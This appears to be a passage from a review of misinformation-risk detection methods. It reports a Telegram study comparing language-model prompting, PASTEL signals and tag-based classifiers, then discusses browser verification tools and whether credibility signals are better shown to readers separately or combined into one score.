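In *The Tag is the Signal*, Wang, Vu and Singhal (2026) applied a version of PASTEL to Telegram messages. They labelled 65,933 messages as high or low risk using published ratings of the websites the messages linked to, then hid the links from the classifiers. Two people hand-labelled another 1,252 messages that had no links. The table gives macro F1 for messages linking to websites outside the training data, messages from channels outside it, and messages without links, which also came from new channels.

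| Method | New websites | New channels | No links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct question to a language model | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| 19 PASTEL signals | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Persuasion strategies first, then a verdict (PCoT) | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Word frequencies | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Four kinds of tag chosen for Telegram | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The 19 questions had clearly outperformed the direct question on news articles, but on Telegram they tied with it in one test and did worse in two. *PCoT* (2025) describes a related method for news and social media posts, in which the model analyses a text's persuasion strategies before judging it. This method did worse than the direct question in all three Telegram tests.

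The best single method was Wang and colleagues' own. They fine-tuned a language model on 560 hand-labelled messages to tag each message's theme, how it framed its claim, any call to action and the evidence it showed. A logistic regression then turned the tags into a risk score. Tags for calls to action, such as "join", "buy" or "donate", were the most useful and reached an F1 of 0.80 by themselves on new websites. Adding tags for evidence did not improve the F1.

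In news articles, calls to action were among the weakest signals and missing evidence was among the strongest. The reversal on Telegram makes sense because much of the risky content there promotes cryptocurrency and similar schemes, and almost all short messages lack evidence. The strength of named signals therefore also depends on the platform, even though a language model can recognise them on each one. Language also matters, since the tagging method scored only 0.57 to 0.58 on Russian and Farsi messages.

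These results concern risk rather than checked facts, so a true message counted as high risk if it linked to a badly rated website. People labeled the messages without links, and they may themselves have treated a call to buy something as a sign of risk, which would help explain the score of 0.91.

### One score or separate signals

Srba and colleagues argue that tools can show signals directly to readers, like the nutrition label on food, instead of combining them into one score. This suits claims that nobody can yet call true or false. It also gives readers something to check. Readers warned that a post cites no source can look for one, whereas those who saw a TweetCred score of 3 out of 7 could not tell from it what was wrong.

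*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the text of an article or post from a web address the user submits, then runs a separate classifier for each of five signals: framing, genre, persuasion techniques, subjectivity and machine-generated text. The tool shows the results in separate tabs and highlights the sentences behind some of them. It also searches databases of fact-checked claims and looks up the websites that the text links to, so the reader gets outside evidence as well as information about style.

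The classifier for machine-generated text has a macro F1 of 0.85, but the one for genre, which separates reporting, opinion and satire, has 0.49, and the one for 23 persuasion techniques has 0.24. Rare techniques lower that last average, but a journalist can still expect many wrong or missing highlights.

Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a conference for fact-checkers, who rated their overall satisfaction with the assistant 3.56 out of 5. In other sessions, journalists and researchers tried it on real content, and their comments led to pop-ups explaining what each classifier measures. The assistant is part of a browser plug-in with more than 140,000 users, but it received only 18,106 requests in 2025. About 31% of requests failed because the program could not extract the page. Social media platforms contribute to these failures because they often change their layout and restrict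 access.

When signals are shown separately, readers can count the same evidence more than once. An angry opinion piece may set off warnings for subjectivity, persuasion and genre, and a reader could treat these as three independent reasons for doubt when they all reflect the same style. A well-designed score can avoid this problem. PASTEL's weighting tries to correct for such overlaps, which is hard to do by eye.

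Readers also differ in which signals they use. Srba and colleagues describe a study of 28 signals in which links, publisher and author contributed most to people's judgements. Academics and students ranked fallacies, partisanship and clickbait titles highly, but social media users did not consider them important. Another study they cite found that accurate AI-based indicators can improve people's ability to detect misinformation. Neither the TweetCred trial nor the survey of fact-checkers measured whether people judged more claims correctly with the tool than without it.
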